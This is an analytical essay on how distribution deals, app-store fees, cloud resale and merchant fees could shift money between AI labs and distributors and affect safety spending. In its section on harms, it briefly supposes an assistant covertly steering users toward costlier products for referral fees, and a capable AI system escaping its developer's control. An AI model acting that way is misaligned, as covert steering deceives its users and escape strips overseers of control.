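# How bargaining power in AI assistant distribution could shape lab revenues and safety spending

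## Who stands between an AI lab and its customers?

An AI assistant, like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that people talk to and give tasks to, such as answering a legal question, comparing flights or buying shoes. Each assistant runs on a model, the trained system that produces its answers. Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few labs reach all of their users directly. They reach the rest through distributors, which are firms that control a channel to users, such as a phone, an operating system, an app store, a messaging service or a cloud computing business that resells models to companies.

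OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Nearly 100 million users were paying for it at the end of September 2026, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). As people do more of their searching and shopping through assistants, the firm that runs the assistant gains influence over which businesses they find. It becomes a gatekeeper if other firms must deal with it to reach a large group of customers, and gatekeepers can usually charge for access. It is not yet clear whether that money would go to the labs or to the device makers, app stores and clouds that carry their models. The split may also matter to people who never use an assistant, because the labs decide how much to spend on preventing harm from what they build.

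### One purchase and one subscription

Suppose an American subscriber wants running shoes and leaves the buying to an agent, an AI program that carries out a task in several steps. OpenAI calls its personal agents dots, and on November 13, 2026 it gave them a way to pay, ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. After the agent finds the shoes, the user reviews the items, total and card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. The shop sets the price, delivers the shoes and handles any return.

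Several firms can make money from a purchase made this way. The shop earns its margin and pays the usual card and processing fees out of it. OpenAI already collects the user's subscription fee and, for now, takes no cut of the purchase. It could later charge the shop a commission or a fee for better placement among the suggestions. Its shopping plans have changed before. Inquisitr notes that OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and quickly moved away from it.

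Sellers can also refuse to deal with AI agents. In the week of the Wallet launch, United Airlines announced that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. LaMontagne recounts in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity, an AI search company, from using its shopping agent on Amazon. If big sellers block an assistant, its owner has less to offer shoppers and less to charge for.

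A user might pay $20 a month for a subscription to an assistant. If the user signs up on the lab's website, the lab receives nearly all of that, after card fees. If the user signs up inside a phone app, the app store may handle the payment and keep a commission. If that commission were $3, a made-up figure, the store's take rate (the share of a sale that an intermediary keeps) would be 15%. The lab would have to pay for the computing that runs the model out of the remaining $17.

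Companies often buy through a cloud provider instead. A firm that wants Anthropic's Claude models can get them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which keeps a share of the bill. Anthropic counts the whole bill as revenue and records the provider's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so its published revenue is larger than what it keeps. The cloud providers also earn money by renting computing to Anthropic, and Amazon and Google own stakes in the company, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut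 back or leave with little or no notice.

The table below gathers the links of the chain. No single sale passes through all of them.

| Firm | What it does | How it can take money |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (the lab) | Trains the model | Usage fees, or a licence fee from another firm's assistant |
| Owner of the assistant | Deals with the user | Subscriptions, commissions on sales, advertising |
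| Device maker or operating system owner | Chooses which assistant the user meets first | Payment for default placement |
| App store | Installs the app and may bill the user | Commission on subscriptions |
| Cloud reseller | Runs models and sells them to businesses | Computing charges, a share of each resold bill |
| Card networks and payment firms | Move the money | A fee on each transaction |
| Merchant or app | Sells the product or service | Its own margin; it can also block agents |

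Default placement, in the third row, means being the assistant or model that a device or service uses unless the user changes it.

### Three positions a lab can hold

A lab can own the assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. OpenAI sets the subscription price, knows its customers, and would bill merchants itself if it decided to charge them. It still needs app stores to get onto phones, and it pays the fees they set.

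A lab can also supply a model to someone else's assistant. In a joint statement with Apple in January, Google (2026) announced that its Gemini models would form the basis for the next generation of Apple's own models, which help power a new version of Siri, the iPhone's assistant. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year (Bloomberg, *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri*, 2026), but Apple keeps the direct relationship with users. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that Apple does not use the Gemini app, the models Google offers its own customers, or Google Search (Miller, *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, 2026). If a merchant one day pays to have Siri recommend its shoes, nothing in that arrangement obviously entitles Google to a share.

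A lab can also own both the model and the distribution. Google trains the Gemini models, runs the Gemini assistant, and controls Android and its main app store. It doesn't have to pay an outside app store on Android phones, but it depends on companies such as Samsung to make most of them.

Google therefore holds at least two of these positions at once, and its cloud business also resells the models of Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI owns the assistant outright on its own website, but on an iPhone ChatGPT is also an option inside the Siri app, which opens with Siri unless the user switches (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Meta has its own messaging services and social networks, but its assistant Muse also reaches people through the App Store of Apple, a rival, where it ranked first ten days after launch (PYMNTS, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT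 as AI Agents Head for Checkout*). Because the same company can be strong in one channel and weak in another, and its revenue depends on how much business goes through each, it is a little misleading to ask whether "the labs" or "the distributors" hold the power.

### Terms for dividing the money

An assistant that brings shoppers and merchants together operates in a two-sided market. Its owner serves two groups that need each other, and how it splits its fees between them affects how much they trade. Suppose the owner wants $2 from each sale, which it could charge to the merchant, the shopper or both. The split matters only when merchants don't add the full fee to the price shoppers pay through the assistant. They often don't, for instance because they keep one price everywhere. A fee on shoppers may then drive shoppers away and give merchants less reason to take part.

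Bargaining power also depends on how many assistants each person uses. A merchant that dislikes ChatGPT's terms can still reach shoppers who switch between it and Muse or Gemini (multihoming), but would struggle to reach those who do everything through ChatGPT (single-homing). It is unclear which habit will become more common. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, expect that an assistant's memory of its user could lock customers in, but also that shopping agents could help people compare offers and move between platforms.

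Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. A firm can have large revenue and earn no rent. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $693 million, by Rijo's account. For a frontier lab, staying in business includes training the next model, which uses up money that might otherwise look like spare profit.

How two firms share the proceeds of a deal depends first on each firm's outside option, which is what it would get without the deal. A phone maker could license a different model, and a lab could rely on its own app. The gain to be divided is whatever the deal adds beyond those outside options. Strictly speaking, bargaining power is the share of that gain a party captures, but in everyday use the phrase also covers the strength of its outside option. A phone maker with a second supplier lined up will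 get better terms even if its share of the gain stays the same. Apple seems to have prepared for the use of other suppliers. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026), its newest operating systems contain code that would let Claude appear inside Siri as ChatGPT already does. The code doesn't confirm a product, but it suggests that Google's place is open to challenge.

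Outside options can also change what firms build. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model an agent that works inside a user's account on a platform such as an online shop. Once the user and the agent's provider have put effort into fitting the agent to that platform, the platform can threaten to shut the agent out and demand a larger share of the gains. Economists call this hold-up. In the model, a provider that expects hold-up invests less both in compliance and in making the agent more useful.

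### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Safety spending means the money, staff and computing power that a lab uses to prevent harm from AI. It includes the sales lost by delaying or limiting a product, which are easy to overlook because they aren't recorded as an expense. ChatGPT Wallet is a small example. OpenAI began with Pro subscribers in the United States and required a security check for every purchase, and both choices presumably reduced the number of transactions.

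Customers notice harms such as card theft, bad advice, a booking for the wrong day or a leak of private files. They can complain, sue or switch to another assistant. This kind of safety is close to ordinary product quality, because a lab that prevents such failures keeps customers or can charge them more.

Some harms to customers are harder to see. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for parties other than the user, such as advertisers or the assistant's developer, whose interests an assistant may serve. For example, an assistant might steer its user towards a more expensive insurance policy because the insurer pays for the referral, and the user may never find out. Fees from merchants strengthen the incentive to do this, and customers who don't notice it have no reason to leave.

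Other harms fall on third parties, who have no part in the transaction. Someone might use a model to defraud strangers or break into a hospital's computers. In catastrophic cases, a model might help a group make a biological weapon, or a very capable system might escape its developer's control. A lab with more than a billion users would have customers among the victims of a large enough catastrophe, but one person's choice of assistant barely changes the risk, so that person has little reason to pay extra for a safer lab. In Zhang and Xu's model, the agent's provider captures only part of the value of reducing risk, and it spends less on safety than would be best for society whenever the platform or third parties bear some of the harm. Their examples are modest, such as privacy leaks and overloaded systems, and their simulations are illustrations rather than estimates. The same reasoning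 applies to larger harms, though, and the gap between what the provider spends and what would be best for society should widen as outsiders bear more of the damage.

The effect of distribution on safety depends largely on whether a failure harms customers or third parties. A lab that earns more from each customer loses more when one leaves, which could by itself be a reason to prevent failures that customers notice. For harm to third parties, the same revenue makes safety spending easier to afford but not necessarily profitable, so the motive has to come from elsewhere, such as liability suits, regulators, fear of scandal, or the convictions of the people in charge. A lab's legal form may also matter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom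 its conduct materially affects, though this duty leaves directors a lot of discretion.

### From market power to safety spending

The argument that connects distribution to safety has five steps, and it can break at any of them.

1. A few assistants come to control access to customers. This will not happen if people use several assistants, or keep going straight to shops and apps.
2. The owners of those assistants charge for access. Sellers that can afford to block agents, as United and Amazon have done, may keep the charges low.
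3. Labs keep a good part of the money. Where Apple owns the assistant, or a cloud holds the customer's account, the distributor may keep it instead.
4. A lab's share of the money changes its capacity for safety spending (whether it can afford it) and its incentive (whether it gains from it). A rich lab may have plenty of capacity and not much incentive.
5. The lab then spends more on safety. It could just as well put the extra money into a larger model.

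Distributors can also affect safety without changing a lab's income. Apple runs its AI features on its own devices and servers under its own privacy standards, even where the underlying technology is Google's. The card networks use tokens that keep card numbers away from OpenAI's agents. A lab that badly needs a distributor may have to accept safeguards it would not have chosen.

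## Will a few assistants control access to customers?

An assistant controls access to its users when a business has no other good way to reach them. Suppose two assistants split a town's shoppers equally, and each shopper uses only one. A shoe shop then needs both assistants to reach the whole town, and either one can charge it for access to half the shoppers. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck, and it disappears if shoppers multihome, meaning they use more than one assistant. Market share alone doesn't determine this control. An assistant with a tenth of all shoppers could hold such a bottleneck, while one with nine-tenths might not if its users also went straight to the shops they like.

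So far, few shoppers arrive through assistants. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, an analysis for the data firm Sensor Tower, reports that AI referrals made up a little over 0.35% of visits to home and garden sites, and more than 1.5% at Walmart and Target, which have both integrated with assistants. These shares are rising quickly, and they exclude people who ask an assistant what to buy and then visit the shop on their own. Agents that complete the whole transaction are rarer still. Siegler (2026), in *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search*, notes that booking through them doesn't seem to be taking off yet. 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. The idea that a few assistants will control access to customers is therefore mostly a forecast. Today's usage figures are relevant to it because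 they show which habits people are forming.

### How much people use each assistant

Estimates of ChatGPT's share range from under half to more than four-fifths, mainly because they count different things. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) cites the data firm Similarweb's estimates of website visits and Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a count of sessions, meaning separate uses of a website or app. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports a survey in which people could name several chatbots, so its percentages are not market shares.

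| What the figure counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI websites, worldwide | October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 林 (Similarweb data) |
| Monthly users | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 林 (Sensor Tower data) |
| Website and app sessions across six chatbots | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | EconoTimes (Graphite estimate) |
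| US adults who ever use it | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% | Pew Research Center |

ChatGPT's share of sessions is so much higher than its share of users partly because its users spend more time with it. Huang puts monthly use at about 215 minutes per ChatGPT user, 120 per Claude user and 100 per Gemini user. In May, Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Claude 245 million and Gemini 662 million, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Together, these figures give ChatGPT roughly 70% of the time that people spend with the three. Website counts also leave out phone apps. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* estimates that total AI use is four to five times larger than web data alone suggest.

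Even so, the market has become less concentrated in one firm. ChatGPT's share of AI website visits fell from around 76% in June 2025 to around 52% in May 2026, according to Salience, before recovering a little by October. Gemini gained most of what ChatGPT lost but has slipped since May. Claude rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year. A few assistants still account for most use. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) finds that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026.

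All of these counts miss a good deal of AI that comes inside other products. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. That figure excludes AI Mode in Google Search, which has more than a billion, and the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in May 2025, mostly through apps people already had, such as WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta has not given a total since, and that count predates Muse. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, had 117 million monthly users in March 2026. The new Siri is too recent to appear in any of these figures. By early November it had been public for only about a month, and Apple had not yet released it in the European Union. One of these built-in assistants could well become a gatekeeper before the change shows up in the chatbot rankings.

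### Why people might settle on one assistant

An assistant that has a year of someone's conversations may know their shoe size, their allergies and how they like to travel. A new assistant has to learn all of this from scratch. If the user connected their email, calendar and payment card to the old assistant, they must also set up each permission again. At the start of 2026, Google began rolling out Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Rivals can ask users for access to some of the same data, but Google already has it.

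Usage data could also favour the largest assistant. Its owner sees more requests, learns which answers people accept, and can improve the product to attract still more users. It is unclear how strong this loop is. Claude's growth from a very small base suggests that a lab can build a product people want without the biggest audience.

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so a large lab can spread the cost over more users. This limits how many labs can stay at the frontier, but it limits the number of assistants much less, because a firm can build an assistant on a rented model.

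Merchants may add to the concentration among assistants. Connecting a shop to an assistant takes work, so a small seller will probably start with the largest one and may not add others. Adding sellers also takes work for the assistant's owner. Jones, a payments consultant, writes in *Will agentic commerce push more merchants into marketplaces?* that when OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout, it chose a smaller set of partners, citing the difficulty of signing up and verifying sellers at scale. He expects assistants to send shoppers mainly to big marketplaces, which have wide catalogues, plenty of reviews and existing commission schemes. If he is right, many small sellers would reach assistants through a marketplace, and the assistant's owner would bargain with a few strong companies instead of thousands of weak ones.

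### How often people switch

*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the largest study of switching, in which Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three co-authors used US card payments from January 2021 to April 2026. They kept only months with at least 20 transactions, so that they were probably seeing each person's main card. This left 82 million consumers, 2.9% of whom paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. Between 20% and 45% of a provider's customers were still paying after a year, and switching rose around major model releases.

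The same study found that paying for several assistants was common but became less common as the services grew more capable. Perhaps people need fewer assistants once each one can do most things. They could then single-home without being loyal, using one assistant at a time but replacing it every few months. A merchant can reach such a person through only one assistant in any given month, so the bottleneck remains. But labs have to keep competing for that person, and may spend much of what they earn from merchants on lower prices or better models for users.

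Other payment data suggest more loyalty. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts from Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who did not also pay for Claude were still subscribed, compared with 72.5% of those who did. Only about 6% of ChatGPT subscribers in the panel also paid for Claude. If those without Claude subscriptions kept leaving at the same rate, about 65% would remain after a year, well above the range in the card study. YipitData warns that it may miss some cancellations, which would make retention look too high. CBS News reported that, in data from the bank PNC, AI subscriptions lasted seven months on average and were "getting stickier".

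Most people pay nothing for assistants, and the evidence on multihoming is weaker for them. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through Reddit forums about technology. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and the median was three. But the respondents were enthusiasts, and trying an assistant once counted as use. Similarweb's worldwide estimates, as reported by Salience, look quite different. They put ChatGPT at 494 million users, Gemini at 310 million and Claude at 86 million, with only 29 million people using all three. That is about a third of Claude's users and 6% of ChatGPT's, though it leaves out people who use only two of them.

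Multihoming also seems to be lopsided. People who use smaller chatbots almost always use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well, according to the OECD.AI team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*. A merchant that refuses a small assistant's terms can therefore reach most of that assistant's users through the larger ones, but it may not be able to reach most of ChatGPT's users through other assistants.

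Taiwan's competition authority interviewed 1,079 AI users by phone in May 2026, and 76.7% of those on free plans said they would move to another free service if quality fell, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch* (2026). But a quarter of users gave habit as a reason for staying with their first AI tool, and 76.3% of paying users said they would keep their subscription after a 10% price rise.

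An episode in March 2026 shows that many people can leave an assistant quickly, at least when they have a strong reason and a good alternative. After OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, removals of the ChatGPT app peaked at roughly 200% above their average. Anthropic had declined to work with the Pentagon, and Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. Huang reports that ChatGPT has led in daily downloads every day since, but by much less than before. Most of ChatGPT's users evidently stayed.

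### What defaults can and cannot do

The best experimental evidence on defaults comes from web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with American desktop users. When they made Google users actively choose a search engine, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid another group to use Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted then preferred to keep it. When they changed the default to Bing, many users never changed it back. Most people chose Google, apparently because they believed it was better, but many changed their minds after trying Bing or didn't bother to switch.

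Assistants differ from search engines in ways that could make defaults either weaker or stronger. People probably notice differences between assistants more easily than differences between pages of search results, and hundreds of millions sought out ChatGPT without any phone maker choosing it for them. But leaving an assistant can mean losing its memory and connections, while people lose almost nothing by leaving a search engine. A default that someone accepts without much thought could become hard to leave a year later.

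Evidence so far suggests that being the default attracts users to an assistant more reliably than it keeps them. Webster (2026) reports in *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* that Microsoft's Copilot leads among Americans who use AI at work, but that the ranking changes when workers can choose their own assistant. Gemini comes with Android phones, but its users spend less than half as much time with it as ChatGPT users spend with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's integration into Siri brought OpenAI far fewer subscriptions than the company had hoped. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had switched to it from a competitor. Habit formed with a first tool might explain the gap, but the two groups could also want different things.

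A screen that asks people to pick an assistant might not increase competition much. Given a choice, most consumers still go to ChatGPT, according to Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026*. A default probably matters most for small requests, such as setting up a delivery or finding a nearby restaurant, where few people would open a separate app for a slightly better result.

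### OpenAI's attempt to become the place where people find software

On September 29, 2026, at its developer conference in San Francisco, OpenAI announced several products that would make ChatGPT harder to leave and harder for software companies to ignore. 張 (2026), in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*, describes them:

- Dots, OpenAI's agents, each run on their own cloud computer with a web browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins.
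- Plugin Extensions let outside developers build apps that have a place in ChatGPT's sidebar, with panels that people can use while they talk to the assistant.
- OpenAI Marketplace sells business software from more than 30 partners, including Adobe and Salesforce. Eligible customers can pay with money they have already committed to OpenAI.
- Sign in with ChatGPT lets subscribers use their plan's allowance inside 16 other services, such as the note-taking app Notion.

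The sign-in service may do the most to discourage switching. If several of a person's other tools run on their ChatGPT allowance, cancelling ChatGPT means finding a new way to pay for those tools too. The marketplace similarly makes switching harder for companies that have already signed a large contract. In return, developers get access to ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI did not announce a billing system or revenue split like those of the app stores, so it has built a way to control access to software before deciding what to charge for it. Developers also have alternatives. Apple has released a preview that lets any app offer its content and actions through Siri, and plans to bring this to users next year. Siegler points out that Apple's approach still centres on apps, and that Apple will presumably vet each integration when a developer submits the app. If supporting both systems takes little work,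 most developers will do so, and neither company will have much software that the other lacks.

### What keeps the market open

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers, and the price of a given level of ability is falling, so a new assistant doesn't need a frontier lab's budget. DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, is among the three assistants with the most app time. But a cheap model doesn't attract users by itself, so open weights and falling prices weaken the labs' bargaining power over assistant makers more than they weaken ChatGPT's ability to keep its users.

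Agents could also make it easier for users to leave a platform. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that platforms keep users partly because moving data between services has been hard, and that agents make it much easier. An agent can translate between data formats, and it can operate a website as a person would if the service offers no official connection. On WebArena, a test of such tasks, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. A new assistant could fetch a user's history from the old one this way. Marro and Torr acknowledge that people might become locked into particular agent frameworks instead, and that many services forbid automated access. The order that kept Perplexity's agent off Amazon shows that a seller can go to court when it cannot block agents technically.

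A new model release helps rival labs as well as the lab that made it. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) found that Claude's user base grows when OpenAI releases a model, and ChatGPT's grows when Anthropic does. An assistant can grow without taking users from another while new people are still starting to use assistants, but this will become harder once most potential users have chosen one.

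### Concentration among models, assistants and devices

Each of these layers gives power to a different firm. If only two or three labs could train a good enough model, they could charge high prices to anyone building an assistant. That isn't the case today. Apple uses Google's technology and seems to have prepared for Claude, and Harvard's D^3 Institute describes a survey in which most businesses use several AI services.

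Concentration among assistants gives power to the companies that deal directly with users, which could be labs such as OpenAI, but also Apple or Meta. The assistant market is more concentrated than the model market because users' habits and saved memories are tied to the assistant rather than the model inside it. Apple could replace the model behind Siri without most users noticing.

Devices are the most concentrated of the three, because nearly all smartphones run Apple's iOS or Google's Android. Webster (2026) reports in *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be the Smartphone* that OpenAI and Amazon are trying to change this by building their own phones. Until those phones sell in large numbers, strong competition between assistants could help Apple, because several labs would bid for one place on the iPhone.

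### When the premise would hold

Before a few assistants could control access to customers, people would have to let them choose sellers for a substantial share of what they buy. A retailer that gets 1% of its visits from AI can refuse an assistant's terms and lose little business. At 20% or 30%, it would risk losing many sales. If people used assistants more, but only to research and compare products, the assistants would gain some influence. But the companies that run them would find it hard to charge a retailer for shoppers who take the advice and then go to the retailer's own site.

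People would also have to do most of their buying through one assistant, though they could talk to several and wouldn't have to stay with the same one for years. Stored cards, addresses and past orders make buying mainly through one assistant fairly likely, for the same reason that many people use one main payment app.

Assistants could control access to customers only if sellers had no other good way to reach them. Amazon and United have customers who look for them by name, but a small hotel or a little-known insurer already relies mostly on intermediaries such as search engines and booking sites. Assistants will therefore probably gain control first over small sellers in markets where people compare many similar offers. Two or three assistants could each have this power at the same time.

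Whether a lab controls access to customers depends on where people make their requests. If they open ChatGPT or Claude to book a hotel, the lab controls the hotel's access to them. If they use the assistant built into their phone, Apple or Google does, and on an iPhone the lab that supplied the model may never learn that the booking took place.

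## Whom would a dominant assistant charge, and how much?

If one or two assistants came to control access to shoppers, their owners would have to decide how much to charge shoppers and how much to charge merchants. A merchant fee that drives away half the shoe shops also makes the assistant less useful to people who want shoes.

### How an intermediary without rivals would set its fees

Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, worked out which fees bring the most profit to an intermediary that has no competitors. In their basic model, both sides pay for each transaction and nothing for joining. Let pₛ be the shopper's fee, pₘ the merchant's fee, and c the intermediary's cost per transaction. Dₛ is the share of shoppers who accept their fee, and Dₘ is the share of merchants who accept theirs. A sale needs a willing shopper and a willing merchant, so the number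 of sales is proportional to Dₛ × Dₘ, and profit is proportional to

(pₛ + pₘ − c) × Dₛ × Dₘ

The most profitable total fee, p = pₛ + pₘ, satisfies

(p − c) / p = 1 / (Eₛ + Eₘ)

and the most profitable split satisfies

pₛ / Eₛ = pₘ / Eₘ

Eₛ is the shoppers' elasticity, roughly the percentage of participating shoppers who drop out when their fee rises by 1%. Eₘ is the same measure for merchants. Profit is a smaller share of the total fee when either group is more likely to drop out over a fee increase.

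Suppose an assistant's owner spends $3 on each purchase, mostly on computing. Shoppers' gains from buying through the assistant rather than another way range evenly from nothing to $5, and merchants' gains from nothing to $10. The owner then profits most by charging the shopper $1 and the merchant $6. At those fees, 80% of shoppers and 40% of merchants take part, so 32% of possible purchases go ahead, and the owner makes $4 on each. If it charged each side $3.50, the total would still be $7, but only 19.5% of possible purchases would go ahead.

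In this example Eₛ is 0.25 and Eₘ is 1.5, so the merchants pay more even though their elasticity is higher. Elasticity compares percentages, and 1% of a $6 fee is six times as much money as 1% of a $1 fee. Measured in cents, the two sides are equally sensitive, because one more cent on either fee drives away about 0.25% of those who pay it. If one side were more sensitive to an extra cent, the owner could shift a cent from that side's fee to the other's and gain sales without lowering its total fee.

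Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, explain this more intuitively by subtracting the fee that one side pays from the cost of serving the other. A purchase costs the assistant's owner $3 but brings in $6 from the merchant, so the owner is $3 ahead before the shopper pays anything. Anything that raises the merchant's fee therefore makes it more worthwhile to attract shoppers with a low fee, which Rochet and Tirole call the "topsy-turvy principle". If merchants' gains ranged up to $13 instead of $10, the best merchant fee would rise to $8 and the best shopper fee would fall to zero.

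Similar businesses have made opposite choices about whom to charge. Console makers sell their machines at or below cost and collect royalties of $7 or $8 on each game, while the makers of operating systems earn their money from users and charge developers little. The choice looks more predictable in shopping. In the examples that Rochet and Tirole list, shopping malls, credit card networks and web portals all treat consumers generously. The malls and card networks earn their profits from shops, and the portals earn theirs from advertisers. A shopping assistant would probably also treat consumers generously and earn its profits from sellers.

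A merchant could undo this by adding the fee to the price it charges through the assistant. Card networks have often prevented that with no-surcharge rules, which require shops to charge the same price for cash and card. The owner of a dominant assistant could impose a similar rule, such as forbidding merchants from charging the assistant's users more than they charge on their own websites. Merchants would then have to absorb the fee or raise prices for everyone, including people who don't use the assistant.

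### When each shopper uses one assistant and merchants use several

A large assistant will probably have rivals. The economist Mark Armstrong, on whose work Rochet and Tirole draw, analysed the fees that arise in a competitive bottleneck, where each user joins only one of several intermediaries and sellers can join them all. Here, the intermediaries would be the assistants.

1. Each assistant brings a shoe shop different customers, so the shop decides about each one separately.
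2. Google can't win the shop away from ChatGPT by charging less. Each owner can therefore charge merchants for access to its own users much as a monopolist would.
3. Every new user brings in merchant fees, so the owners compete for users with lower prices, better service or a free product.
4. The price to users settles at the cost of serving a user, minus the merchant fees that the user brings in, plus whatever markup the user's attachment to that assistant allows.

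Suppose it costs $8 a month to serve a user, merchants pay $6 a month to reach that user, and users are loyal enough to allow a $3 markup. The user then pays $5. If merchants' payments rise to $9, the user's price falls to $2 and the assistant's owner still earns $3. The whole increase goes to users, so high merchant fees can go together with modest profits.

*Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts* models a market in which sellers regard the intermediaries as interchangeable but buyers have preferences among them. In this model, the intermediaries subsidise buyers, and sellers keep none of the gains from trade but still choose to join several intermediaries. But Belleflamme and Peitz (2018) found that, compared with markets where both sides use one intermediary, letting one side use several sometimes benefits that side and can benefit both.

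Merchants have considerably more bargaining power if shoppers also use several assistants. In Rochet and Tirole's example of card networks, when Visa lowers its merchant fees, merchants become more tempted to refuse the more expensive American Express card, provided that many of its holders also carry a Visa card. For the same to happen with assistants, shoppers must be willing to buy through either of two assistants, not just have both apps on their phones.

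Competition also doesn't always return the whole fee to users. Once an assistant is free, its owner can't easily cut the price further, because paying people to use it would attract fake accounts. The owner can offer free users a better model or more messages, but it may keep part of any further increase in merchant fees. A leading assistant can also keep part of its fees if its rivals earn less per user. If merchants paid ChatGPT $6 per user and a smaller rival only $2, the rival couldn't afford to cut its prices as far, so OpenAI wouldn't have to give up the full $6 to stay ahead.

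Under this theory, a lab's profit from merchants depends heavily on how attached its users are. In the card payment data described earlier, more than half of a provider's paying customers had left after a year, which suggests a small markup. Saved memories and connected accounts could make users more attached and raise the markup. Until that happens, much of the money from merchants would probably pay for users' computing.

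### What access is worth to a merchant

The highest fee a merchant will accept depends on how many sales it would lose without the assistant. Suppose a merchant makes 100 sales a month through an assistant, each for $100 with a $20 margin, for a total margin of $2,000. If the merchant left the assistant, some of those customers would still find it another way. If it would lose 70 of the 100 sales, it would still earn $600 on the other 30, so the assistant is worth $1,400 to it, or $14 for each of the 100 sales. If it would lose only 20, it will pay no more than $4 a sale.

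The highest fee is the margin multiplied by the share of sales the merchant would lose. The table applies this to a $100 sale.

| Merchant's margin | Would lose 20% of the sales | Would lose 40% | Would lose 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | $2 | $3.50 |
| $20 | $4 | $8 | $14 |
| $50 | $10 | $20 | $35 |

These are ceilings, and a merchant that bargains well will pay less. If the merchant with the $14 ceiling and the assistant's owner split the gain equally, the fee would be $7. Most merchants are too small to negotiate, so the owner would probably set standard fees, perhaps by type of product. A single 4% fee would drive away every merchant in the table with a $5 margin, while most merchants with $50 margins would have accepted a much higher one.

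How much a merchant would lose by leaving an assistant also depends on its competitors. If one shoe shop leaves ChatGPT, its users will still see other shops' shoes, and the shop might lose 70% of the sales it made there. If every shoe shop left together, people would have to buy shoes elsewhere, and each shop might lose only 20%. A shop that makes a $20 margin on each sale would therefore agree to pay up to $14 a sale when acting alone, even though access is worth only $4 a sale to the shops as a group. Merchants have a lot to gain from acting together, if they can do so lawfully.

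### When the assistant also chooses the product

Unlike a card network, an assistant may choose which products its users buy, which gives its owner another source of income. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock online shop in which AI agents built on different models chose among the same products. The products' market shares differed greatly between models. Changing the model could therefore shift sales between merchants even if prices and quality stayed the same, and merchants would presumably pay to influence the assistant's choices.

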